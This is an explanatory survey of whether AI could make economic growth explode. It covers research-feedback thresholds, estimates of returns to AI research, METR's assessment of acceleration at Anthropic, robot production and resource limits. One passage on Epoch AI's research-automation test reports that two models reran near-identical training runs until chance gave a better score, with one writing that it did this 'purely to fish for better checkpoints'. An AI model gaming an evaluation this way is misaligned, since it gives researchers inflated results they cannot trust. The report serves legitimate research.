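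Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of tasks, which is below the threshold, would still double the economy's long-run growth rate. Below the threshold, each round of feedback is a fixed fraction of the round before, so the rounds add up to a finite total. That total rises slowly while the fraction is small and very steeply as it approaches 1, so going from no automation to 8% has less effect than going from 8% to 13%.

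Davidson and colleagues estimate when a singularity would arrive by simulating the economy with parameters based on recent trends in AI. If AI takes over all software research and 5% of the tasks in each other sector, a singularity arrives within six years. The left side of the condition is then about 1.33, compared with about 1.13 if AI automated 15% of tasks in every sector and 1.51 if it automated 20%. If the automated share were just above the 13% threshold, the singularity could take many decades to arrive.

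### How firm the thresholds and dates are

The low threshold depends mostly on hardware, and the estimate for hardware comes from the history of one product. If the returns to hardware research were 2 instead of 5, the threshold for equal automation everywhere would rise from 13% to 22%. At returns of 1, it would be 28%. These shares are still modest, so the general finding would hold even if the estimate were far too high. But automating 20% of hardware research would no longer be enough on its own to make growth accelerate.

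A small error in estimated returns matters more for software. With returns of 0.9, fully automating software research alone would lead to slowing progress, while with returns of 1.1 it would lead to a singularity. The next section covers how researchers estimate returns, but no available estimate is precise enough to tell these cases apart. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* raises a more basic problem. Returns can be measured only at the levels of technology already reached, but a singularity also depends on returns at every later level, so returns above 1 today are evidence for a singularity but don't prove that one is coming.

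All of these returns come from human researchers. Aghion and colleagues suggest that an AI that can absorb far more of what is already known may escape the burden of knowledge. Fishing out would still affect it, because a more capable researcher doesn't increase the number of ideas left to find. To the extent that human research became harder because people had too much to learn, existing estimates of r are too low for AI.

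The simulated date is much weaker evidence than the thresholds. The simulation starts from unrealistic rates of investment, and the date of a singularity depends heavily on the initial growth rate, as it does in Roodman's forecast. The thresholds don't depend on the starting point in this way.

The simulation also assumes that AI takes over a share of tasks at the outset and that this share never changes. In practice, companies would take years to hand over even 5% of the work in most sectors, which would delay the singularity. They would also be unlikely to stop at 5%, and further automation would bring the singularity forward. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

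A bigger problem is the assumption that plentiful machine work can make up for scarce human work. Davidson and colleagues take it from a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira, and a figure as low as 13% would be impossible without it. Aghion and colleagues point out that Zeira's model fits history badly. The model implies that growth and capital's share of income should both have risen as machines took over more tasks, but in the United States both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century.

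Aghion and colleagues find that if every research task is essential, a one-time increase in automation makes technology better than it would have been but doesn't change its long-run growth rate. Growth stays higher only if automation continues. When AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect as exponential growth in the number of researchers. Growth is then faster but constant, without a singularity. Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks from essential tasks are important, but extend their model to show that sufficiently fast automation can overcome them.

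Firms also need a reason to do the research. A company that invents something profits from it only until a competitor invents something better, and AI would shorten that period. In one model by Aghion and colleagues, machines do the first step of each innovation and people do the second. As the machines' step becomes instantaneous, the reward for the human step falls to zero, and growth tapers off.

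Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, find a milder version of this effect. In their model, firms choose between safe, incremental inventions and risky combinations of distant ideas. At first, AI encourages the risky combinations by making them easier. But under some conditions, firms return to incremental work once automation passes a certain level, because competitors would replace a breakthrough too soon for it to be profitable. Knowledge may still grow faster, since inventions arrive more often, but its growth can also slow. Both models describe possible effects, but neither estimates their size in a real economy.

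Even if the returns are high and firms have every incentive to pursue them, each round of improvement takes time. The equations above assume that every gain feeds back into research instantly. In the r = 2 case, the tenth doubling takes 16 days and the twentieth takes 12 hours, but researchers may need months to design and train a new model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that a singularity is impossible unless the time each round takes shrinks towards zero, however large the gain from each round.

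Suppose that each doubling in the r = 2 case takes one such trip, and that no trip can take less than three months. This limit doesn't affect the first five doublings, which take 34 months in total. After that, every doubling takes three months, so growth is exponential, by a factor of 16 a year, until the ideas run out. That would still be very fast. Even a steady tenfold speed-up of research would produce a decade of progress every year.

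The minimum time needed for an improvement differs greatly between kinds of research. An AI system can revise the tools and instructions around a model in seconds, but better training methods take months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Hardware research has by far the largest weight in Davidson and colleagues' condition for accelerating growth, and it includes the research with the slowest feedback.

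## How much AI already speeds up research

Whether the research loop is closing depends on the two quantities in the condition f × r > 1, where f is the share of software research that AI does and r is the returns to that research. Economists were estimating r before AI could do much research. During 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators also published measurements of how much research AI does and how quickly AI is improving.

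### Estimating the returns to software research

When technology grows at a steady rate, r is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Few fields keep good records of either. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, estimates r for the chess program Stockfish, which has good records of both. Volunteers test proposed changes to Stockfish in large numbers of recorded games, which measure both the research effort and the gain in playing strength. A gain on a fixed computer can be converted into the extra computing power that would have had the same effect. The estimate of r was about 0.8, but it was too imprecise to rule out 1.

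The data for AI models are rougher. Technology here means training efficiency, or how much less computing power developers need each year to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from an estimate that efficiency triples every year. Staff at the leading companies and the world's stock of AI chips have each roughly tripled every year too, so r is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. The other estimates they collect put efficiency growth at 1.5 to 10 times a year, and staff may have only doubled each year. The table shows r for each combination.

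| Yearly gain in training efficiency | r if research effort triples each year | r if research effort doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models) | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 2.5 times (frontier models) | 0.83 | 1.32 |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| 3.5 times (all software improvements) | 1.14 | 1.81 |
| 10 times (all software improvements) | 2.10 | 3.32 |

The estimates fall on both sides of 1 because nobody outside the companies knows either growth rate well. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of efficiency growth by nearly a factor of ten.

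Eth and Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), concluded that the feedback from better AI could more than offset the growing difficulty of research. They argue that training efficiency understates the gain from better software, which also makes each AI researcher more capable. Ho and Whitfill replied to both sides of the debate later that year in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Historical data can't show which side is right, because staff and computing power grew together and either could have produced the progress. A company could find out by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead, or asking research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

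### Whether more researchers need more chips

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 research computing power on experiments and 10% on the final training of its products. AI labour could multiply within months, but a fixed number of chips can run only so many experiments. If every idea needs a large test, most of the additional AI researchers would be waiting for chips, but the shortage matters less if they can pick better experiments or learn as much from smaller ones.

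In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well research labour can substitute for computing power, using AI companies' responses to changes in the relative price of researchers and chips. Their results were inconclusive. Labour appeared to substitute well if small experiments are informative, but hardly at all if experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

A related problem is that some improvements work only at large scale. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* describes experiments on algorithms discovered between 2012 and 2023, in which the efficiency gains grew as the models grew. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the equation

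C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used in training. If A and T are both 10, C is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, because T is now the smaller of the two. Raising T to 20 takes C to 400. In such a world, automated research would produce a pile of good algorithms that developers couldn't use until they had built more data centres.

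But the pattern may reflect what developers were looking for. They expected to have more chips every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that suit large models. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might find different methods.

### What AI agents complete without help

The most direct evidence on f is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates that in October its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users about $23,000.

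A success rate of 46% does not mean that f is 0.46, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and presumably keep the ones that agents do badly. A few hours' work is also a small part of a project that may take months. But researchers probably hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, in which case the doubling since March understates the progress.

The unevenness could also limit the loop. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If both use the same amount of computing power at first, improving that one can at most halve the total. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down again, unless AI also learned to improve the other process.

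Two studies tested whether agents can manage a whole project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave two leading models 3,000 hours each of computing on specialised chips and asked them for a new training technique that would beat a strong existing one. The benchmark was a technique human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that paper or had internet access.

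OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but its method made training much slower, and adjusting for speed reduced the figure to 15%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced a technique that brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it did so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still fell short of its result, so having the idea is only part of the difficulty.

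*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test with a similar result. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors judged the answer. In both cases the agents did all of the engineering without help, but the authors rejected the research.

These tests cover only three research problems, and the models tested are already out of date. Like OpenAI's figures, though, the results show that agents are much better at carrying out research that somebody else has planned than at deciding what to try and judging honestly whether it worked. A high f therefore seems achievable for the engineering part of AI research, but these tests give no sign of an f near 1, which acceleration requires if r is close to 1.

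### Whether AI is improving faster

If AI were already speeding up research a great deal, AI should be improving faster than it used to. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, looked for evidence of this at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks there up to the end of October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no other payment.

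The published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%.

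Outsiders can't check that guess. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

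A plausible rival explanation is that Anthropic may have benefited from training models to reason at length before answering, a year after OpenAI did. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company began this kind of training. Nobody thinks AI agents were responsible for that. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the idea that reasoning training speeds up progress, since it finds that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but claims that AI is keeping the pace high now. Anthropic redacted the evidence for that claim.

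If METR is right, AI must have multiplied the work of Anthropic's researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubled pace. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability depends on software and training chips. Only software sped up, so to double the overall pace it must have improved two to three times as fast as before. Software progress in turn depends on labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments grew no faster, labour must have been multiplied by the square of that factor, which is four to nine. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, leaving harder ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of 12. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Cotra's calculation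 assumes that AI caused the speed-up and that labour and experiments matter equally.

Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that progress doubled although the computing power used for training grew no faster than before. Davidson concludes that this counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips, but not against the milder view that a chip shortage would cap progress at several times today's pace.

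OpenAI has released figures for a different measure, pretraining loss, which is a model's error in predicting unseen text after the first stage of its training. The text in this case was OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

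A sevenfold acceleration is weaker evidence than a twofold one that AI is speeding up research. Loss also falls when a company trains on more chips. The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, with plenty of unused computing power available. That would produce the same sudden acceleration without any help from AI.

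Loss also leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems, as Anthropic's chief scientist points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). That paper also publishes Anthropic's own loss figures. Broader indices of capability show no bend like the one in OpenAI's figures. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

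### From a measured speed-up to a sustained one

Research can run twice as fast without continuing to accelerate. For that, each improvement in AI has to raise research effort enough to produce a larger improvement next time. Cunningham and colleagues work out how much is enough if the number of people and chips stays fixed. Their condition is

r × (rise in research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

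Capability is the score on Epoch's index, and a unit of efficiency is a 2.7-fold gain. They assume that software efficiency affects capability as much as training computing power does, and in past models a 2.7-fold increase in computing power went with about 6.5 more points. With r at 1, each point must then raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

The estimate of how much AI has actually raised productivity compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the time of the earlier model found no clear benefit to engineers, and one found that AI slowed them down. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of 15%.

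The true figure was probably lower still. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Labour is also only part of research effort. If it counts for half, a fourfold gain in labour doubles the total, an increase of a little over 4% per point.

However, the threshold is as uncertain as r. If r is 2.1, as in the table's highest estimate with effort tripling, the threshold falls to about 7% and the loop may already have passed it. If r is 0.83, the threshold is 18%. The gain per point is also likely to rise, because improving a capable model helps researchers more than improving a weak one. If Anthropic's staff had become 12 times as productive over the same 16 points, the gain would be 15.5% a point, just over the threshold for an r of 1. But the report of a 12-fold increase concerns newer internal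 models, which have presumably gained more than 16 points, and it has the same weaknesses as the report of a fourfold increase.

AI is probably speeding up AI research substantially, and the speed-up is growing. The available figures suggest that this feedback loop could not yet keep accelerating without more chips and people, but they don't rule out that it could soon.

### Mathematics as a second case

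Mathematics needs few experiments, and a computer can check a finished proof, so plentiful AI labour faces fewer delays there than in AI research. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and 16 times the annual rate of the best earlier year, which had four. Among the top 300 problems, only a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

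This makes it hard to argue that AI can help only with the routine parts of research. Feedback partly explains the contrast with Epoch AI's test. An AI system can try thousands of approaches to a proof, and a wrong one fails the check. Testing a new training method takes hours of computing, and the result is noisy enough that a useless method can look good.

The implications for productivity are much less clear. In growth models, knowledge counts only by how much it raises output, so a famous theorem that nobody uses adds nothing to A. Mathematicians believed many conjectures before anyone proved them, and if engineers already relied on one, its proof changes no product. Other results may turn out to be useful, but someone has to build something with them first. Even a 16-fold rise in solved problems could therefore leave TFP growth almost unchanged for years.

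The pace may not last. At 32 problems every six months, the remaining 68 would be solved in about 13 months. Mathematicians will pose new questions, but part of the jump comes from AI working through a backlog that people took decades to build. That part is a level effect, in the sense used in the first section.

The results matter more for growth if other research resembles mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with tasks whose results are easy to check, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. Narrow capabilities alone could accelerate improvements in software efficiency. Broad capabilities would not accelerate too if each gain in efficiency improved them less than the last, for instance because data on messier work are scarce. AI could then solve old mathematical puzzles and make breakthroughs in computational chemistry while progress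 elsewhere stayed slow. However, a narrow system might also discover a way of learning that made AI better at everything.

Hardware research, which has the most weight in Davidson and colleagues' condition, is a borderline case. Engineers can check much of a chip's design by simulation, which suits AI well. But they still have to build a new manufacturing process and make chips with it to find out whether it works.

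## How replacing workers with machines raises growth

Growth could also speed up without any new ideas, if machines could do the work that now needs people. A firm can turn part of this year's output into more machines, but not into more workers. This is why investment alone doesn't produce fast growth today, though it might if machines could replace workers.

### Why investment alone runs out

In the growth model that the economist Robert Solow published in 1956, people save a fraction s of output and invest it in new capital, while a fraction δ of existing capital wears out each year. Capital therefore grows at

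growth rate of K = s × (Y/K) − δ

where Y/K is output per unit of capital. Suppose that people save 20% of output, each dollar of capital yields 40 cents of output a year, and 5% of capital wears out. Capital then grows by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year.

If the number of workers stays the same, this growth can't last. Each new machine has fewer people to run it and adds less than the one before, so Y/K falls. Once it reaches 0.25, savings are just enough to replace the capital that wears out, and growth stops. With α at one third, that happens after capital has roughly doubled and output has risen by only about a quarter. From then on, output per worker can grow only through better technology.

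### Machines that do part of the work

Now let machines do a fraction f of the tasks that workers used to do. If plentiful machine work can make up for scarce human work, as in the research equation earlier, K^f × L^(1−f) takes the place of L, and the production function becomes

Y = A K^(α + f(1−α)) × L^((1−f)(1−α))

When machines take over a fraction f of workers' tasks, capital's exponent rises from α to α + f(1−α). If α is one third, the exponent rises to 0.67 when machines do half of the tasks, 0.93 when they do 90%, and 1 when they do all of them. Long-run growth equals TFP growth divided by one minus this exponent. If TFP grows 1.3% a year, the economy grows about 2% a year without automation, 4% with half of the tasks automated, and nearly 20% with 90% automated.

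The economy may take decades to reach these rates. Starting from the saving, output and depreciation figures above, an economy with 90% automation would be growing by only about 5% a year after ten years, and would need about 65 years to reach 10%. Capital can't grow faster than savings allow, and output per unit of capital (Y/K) rises only slowly as technology improves.

The formula for partial automation also rests on the same assumption as Zeira's model, which fits history badly, as Aghion and colleagues pointed out.

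### Why full automation is not enough

Under full automation (f = 1), labour drops out of the equation and output is proportional to capital. A new machine no longer needs a person to run it, so Y/K stays constant and growth continues at s × (Y/K) − δ. A technical note by the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, uses the same formula. The table shows growth under full automation, assuming that technology doesn't improve and 5% of capital wears out each year.

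| Share of output saved | Output per unit of capital | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4 | 3% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 11% |
| 40% | 0.4 | 11% |
| 40% | 0.8 | 27% |

A fully automated economy would grow by only 3% a year if it saved 20% of its income and used expensive machines. Its growth could approach 30% only if machines were cheap for what they produce and people invested much more.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how cheap machine workers must be for growth to exceed 30% a year. In their model, which also has no technological progress, each must cost less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. They assume that AI could match a person by doing as much computation as a human brain, about 10^15 operations a second. At 2023 prices, that would cost about $15,000 per worker, so a saving rate of 20% would be enough. Growth of 30% at that saving rate implies a Y/K of about 1.5,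 nearly four times the figure in the table's first row.

The estimate of the brain's computation could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. At $150,000 per worker, people would have to save all their income to reach 30% growth. But hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, which would make up a tenfold difference in a little over eight years. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies and assumes that depreciation is negligible. If machines wore out at 30% a year, the required saving rate would double to 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached.

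The number of available chips matters as well as their price. Trammell and Korinek estimate that Nvidia's chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI workers if software were as efficient as the brain. This capacity has doubled about every ten months, and at that pace it would match the US labour force of 165 million in under three and a half years.

### Which work machines have to take over

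Trammell and Korinek classify growth models by whether machines take over production, research or both.

| Work that machines take over | Further assumption | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Technology stays the same | Constant, at a rate set by saving and the cost of machines |
| Production | Technology improves at a constant rate | Superexponential |
| Production | As above, but land is fixed and earns 5% of income | Constant, about 13 times today's rate |
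| Research | Returns to research of one third | Constant, about 1.5 times today's rate |
| Both | Land is not a limit | Superexponential |

In the simplest of these models, a machine can build A new machines a year. If A stays the same, the number of machines grows exponentially. If A rises, the number might double in the first year and triple in the second. The fixed supply of land prevents this acceleration, but capital's exponent is still 0.95, so TFP growth of 1.3% eventually leads to growth of 26% a year. As with partial automation, the economy reaches that rate quickly only if machines are cheap or saving is high.

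Machines might not have to replace workers everywhere to raise growth. If machines could make more machines without human help, capital could grow at 27% a year while people still helped to produce consumer goods. If α were one third in consumer goods, consumption would then grow by 9% a year. This requires an elasticity of substitution of at least 1 in consumer goods. Below that, the shortage of workers would hold consumption back however many machines there were.

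Full automation could eventually happen even if machines never became cheaper. Trammell and Korinek point out that if machines could do all work at some fixed cost, rising wages would eventually make them worth building. This is a reason to expect fast growth at some point, but not by any particular date.

### Even odds and a surprising model

In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. Moll and Imas consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years but make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so the two views are compatible.

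Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections and judged most of them unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Several unlikely obstacles can still pose a large combined risk. If six independent obstacles each had a 10% chance of preventing explosive growth, the chance of avoiding them all would be 53%. The actual objections are not independent, though, because several depend on how much a few remaining human tasks would limit output.

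One objection is that governments could restrict AI, as many have restricted nuclear power. Erdil and Besiroglu think nuclear weapons are a closer parallel, because AI could bring military advantage as well as wealth, and arms control has only partly stopped those weapons from spreading. They add that England once banned the export of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took both abroad from the 1780s, and Parliament had given up on the bans by the 1840s.

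Another objection is that automation could be slow. Even a 10,000-fold rise in output would mean growth of only 12% a year if it took 80 years. But Erdil and Besiroglu expect full automation at most 30 to 40 years after AI first has a noticeable effect on the economy.

Growth might also run into a limit that nobody has thought of. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate a 40% chance that a new bottleneck would appear before growth sped up another tenfold. They base this on the long acceleration in growth after the invention of farming, which ended when population growth stopped keeping up. They then lower the figure substantially, partly because energy, land and capital seem to leave enough room for such a speedup. Few people in 1800 would have listed falling birth rates as a limit on growth, so being unable to name a bottleneck in advance is weak evidence that there isn't one.

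*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's more detailed model, whose forecasts appeared in the first section. Investors in the model pay for computing power and research, which make AI capable of more tasks. Automating those tasks raises output. Investors then decide how much of that output to reinvest in AI, though building capacity too quickly costs extra.

The model's developers expected fast growth, but Epoch AI reports that they were surprised to see it arrive well before full automation. They call the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. To make the forecasts more conservative, they added uncertainty about how much AI can automate, workers who can't switch tasks, and AI developers who capture only part of the value they create. With all three additions, the model still produced growth of 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and more than 30% near full automation.

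The model is weakest on investment. It implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. The model's developers attribute this figure to the value of reaching full automation sooner, since workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. Allowing for doubts about how far automation can go and for AI developers' limited share of the value lowers the figure only to 15% of world output.

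Actual spending is far lower. Trammell and Korinek put US spending on all information-processing equipment in 2024 at $0.5 trillion, less than 2% of GDP. Companies have since greatly increased their AI spending, but it remains far below the model's recommended level. Epoch AI's researchers can't fully explain the gap, but see it as some evidence that the world invests too little. Investors may also know about obstacles that the model leaves out, such as the difficulty of automating physical work. Because heavy investment drives much of the model's growth, its dates are less reliable than its finding that partial automation can have large effects.

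### How fast machines could build more machines

Models with a single kind of capital don't account for the fact that a steelworks can't make computer chips. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) distinguishes between industries, using US government tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. It assumes that robots and computers replace all workers and that production methods stay as they were in 2017, then calculates the fastest rate at which every industry could expand together. Physical output could double roughly every year if the economy reinvested everything, or every 20 months if it reinvested half.

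The LessWrong series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) gives a more detailed calculation, in which output doubles in about 15 months if factories keep their present hours and in 10 or 11 months if they run around the clock. An economy that reinvested all its output at a Y/K of 0.4 would take about two years. The modelled economy grows faster partly because it consists mostly of machinery, metals and construction, with few of the houses and shops that make up much of today's capital. Other estimates that assume full automation are similar, including one by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought.

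Robots are a small part of the cost. Binder assumes a mass-produced humanoid robot costs $30,000. If it replaces labour worth $30 an hour and works day and night, it does about $260,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. Only the first robots would pay for themselves that quickly, because wages for the same work would fall as robots became common. But the time output takes to double doesn't depend on wages. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, output would double in a little over two years.

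Chips may be a bigger problem. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that production of the most advanced chips could limit overall growth because it is complex and takes years to expand. Binder replies that chips are a small share of the capital required, but concedes that such a bottleneck might not show up in the tables because they group chip production into a broader industry.

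The first doubling would take longer than a year, because today's economy makes too few machine tools relative to other goods. Binder uses electricity and other utilities as a proxy for the size of the economy. If half of output is reinvested and new capital takes six months to come into use, utilities output doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3 years. That is growth of about 17% a year at first and 35% afterwards, so even after full automation the economy would take several years to pass the 30% threshold.

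For these figures, Binder assumes that a planner directs investment perfectly and that robots can do every job from the first day. Both assumptions make growth look faster. A third, that technology never improves, makes it look slower. Binder measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because goods that machines make in huge numbers would become very cheap. GDP could therefore grow more slowly than the number of robots and factories.

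### Robots and factories today

Robot production is starting from a very low level. According to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but the robots were mostly used for research and marketing, since few of them can do useful work yet. Production of industrial robot arms, a mature product, was about 570,000 a year and took eight years to double.

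Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if funding is unlimited, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current production is enough for only about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. Denain and Rivière conclude that manufacturers could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

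Ten million robots working around the clock would put in about as many hours as 44 million full-time workers. That would add substantially to the world's workforce but would not come close to replacing it. The estimate leaves out the feedback that Binder's calculation depends on, in which robots help to build other robots. It is therefore best read as a forecast for the first few years, before that feedback becomes important.

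### Energy, land and minerals

Resource limits apply to slow growth too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* quotes the historian Ian Morris, who argues that the world lacks the resources to make today's economy 30 times bigger without profound changes. The economy would grow that much in about a century at 3.5% a year, but at 30% a year people would have only 13 years to make the same changes.

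Land could run short before energy does. Trammell and Korinek note that people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as reaches the earth's surface as sunlight. That leaves at least five times as much room for growth as Erdil and Besiroglu's thousandfold estimate, but at 30% growth the extra room would last only six years. Towns and cities cover about 1.5 million of the earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so if built-up land grew as fast as output, 30% growth would use up the rest in 16 years.

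Binder estimates that minerals would slow growth very little. As companies used up the best deposits, mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc might need two to three times as much capital per tonne. But mining is only about 1% of output, so the economy's growth rate would fall by about two percentage points.

Oil is scarcer. Companies have already extracted roughly half of the recoverable supply, and building an economy four times as large with today's methods would use up most of the rest. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. Binder estimates that an economy running on solar power, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double. That may be optimistic for solar power. Binder agrees with a commenter that four hours of battery storage would not make it reliable, and more batteries could be expensive.

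Construction delays matter more as growth speeds up. In an economy that doubles every ten months, the materials tied up in a two-year building project could otherwise have contributed to more than a doubling of output. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. With delays of six months for buildings and about five weeks for equipment, Binder's estimate of the doubling time rises from 10 or 11 months to about 13. A more detailed calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which uses a separate delay for each industry, gives about 12 months.

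## How tasks that stay human hold growth back

The growth rates calculated so far for partial automation are based on the assumption that plentiful machine work can make up for scarce human work. Many economists doubt this. If people still have to do some essential tasks, those tasks can limit the whole economy, however productive machines become at everything else.

### Why infinite output of one task can leave total output finite

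The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can use more of one task in place of another. If one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, σ is 1 when firms respond by using about 10% more of it relative to the other, and 0.5 when they use only about 5% more. At a σ of zero, firms would use the two in fixed proportions, as people do with left and right shoes.

Consider an economy with two equally important tasks. Machines produce an amount M of the first and people produce an amount H of the second. For any σ other than 1, total output is

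Y = (M^((σ−1)/σ) + H^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

With σ at 0.5, both inner exponents are −1, and the equation simplifies to

Y = 1 / (1/M + 1/H)

As M grows, 1/M shrinks towards zero and Y approaches H. The table shows what happens if H stays at 2 and machine output keeps doubling.

| Machine output (M) | Total output (Y) | Growth since the previous row | Machines' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | | 50% |
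| 4 | 1.33 | 33% | 33% |
| 8 | 1.60 | 20% | 20% |
| 16 | 1.78 | 11% | 11% |
| 32 | 1.88 | 6% | 6% |
| Infinite | 2.00 | | 0% |

Infinite machine output only doubles total output. But when σ is 1, the equation becomes Y = √(M × H), and infinite machine output makes total output infinite. This is why models of AI depend so much on whether σ is 1 or below 1.

Economists call a task that limits output in this way a weak link. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) repeats Jones's example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because the cold had made its rubber seals, called O-rings, brittle. The accident partly inspired economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory of economic development.

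### Baumol's cost disease

In the table, machines earn a smaller share of income as they improve. The economist William Baumol described the same effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, in the 1960s, using live music as an example. A string quartet needs as many players and minutes as it did two centuries ago. But musicians' pay has to rise with wages elsewhere, or they would take other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. If people keep going anyway, more of their spending goes to work that hardly improves, and average productivity growth slows. Aghion and colleagues applied this idea to AI in 2017, arguing that growth may depend less on what machines do well than on essential work that is hard to improve.

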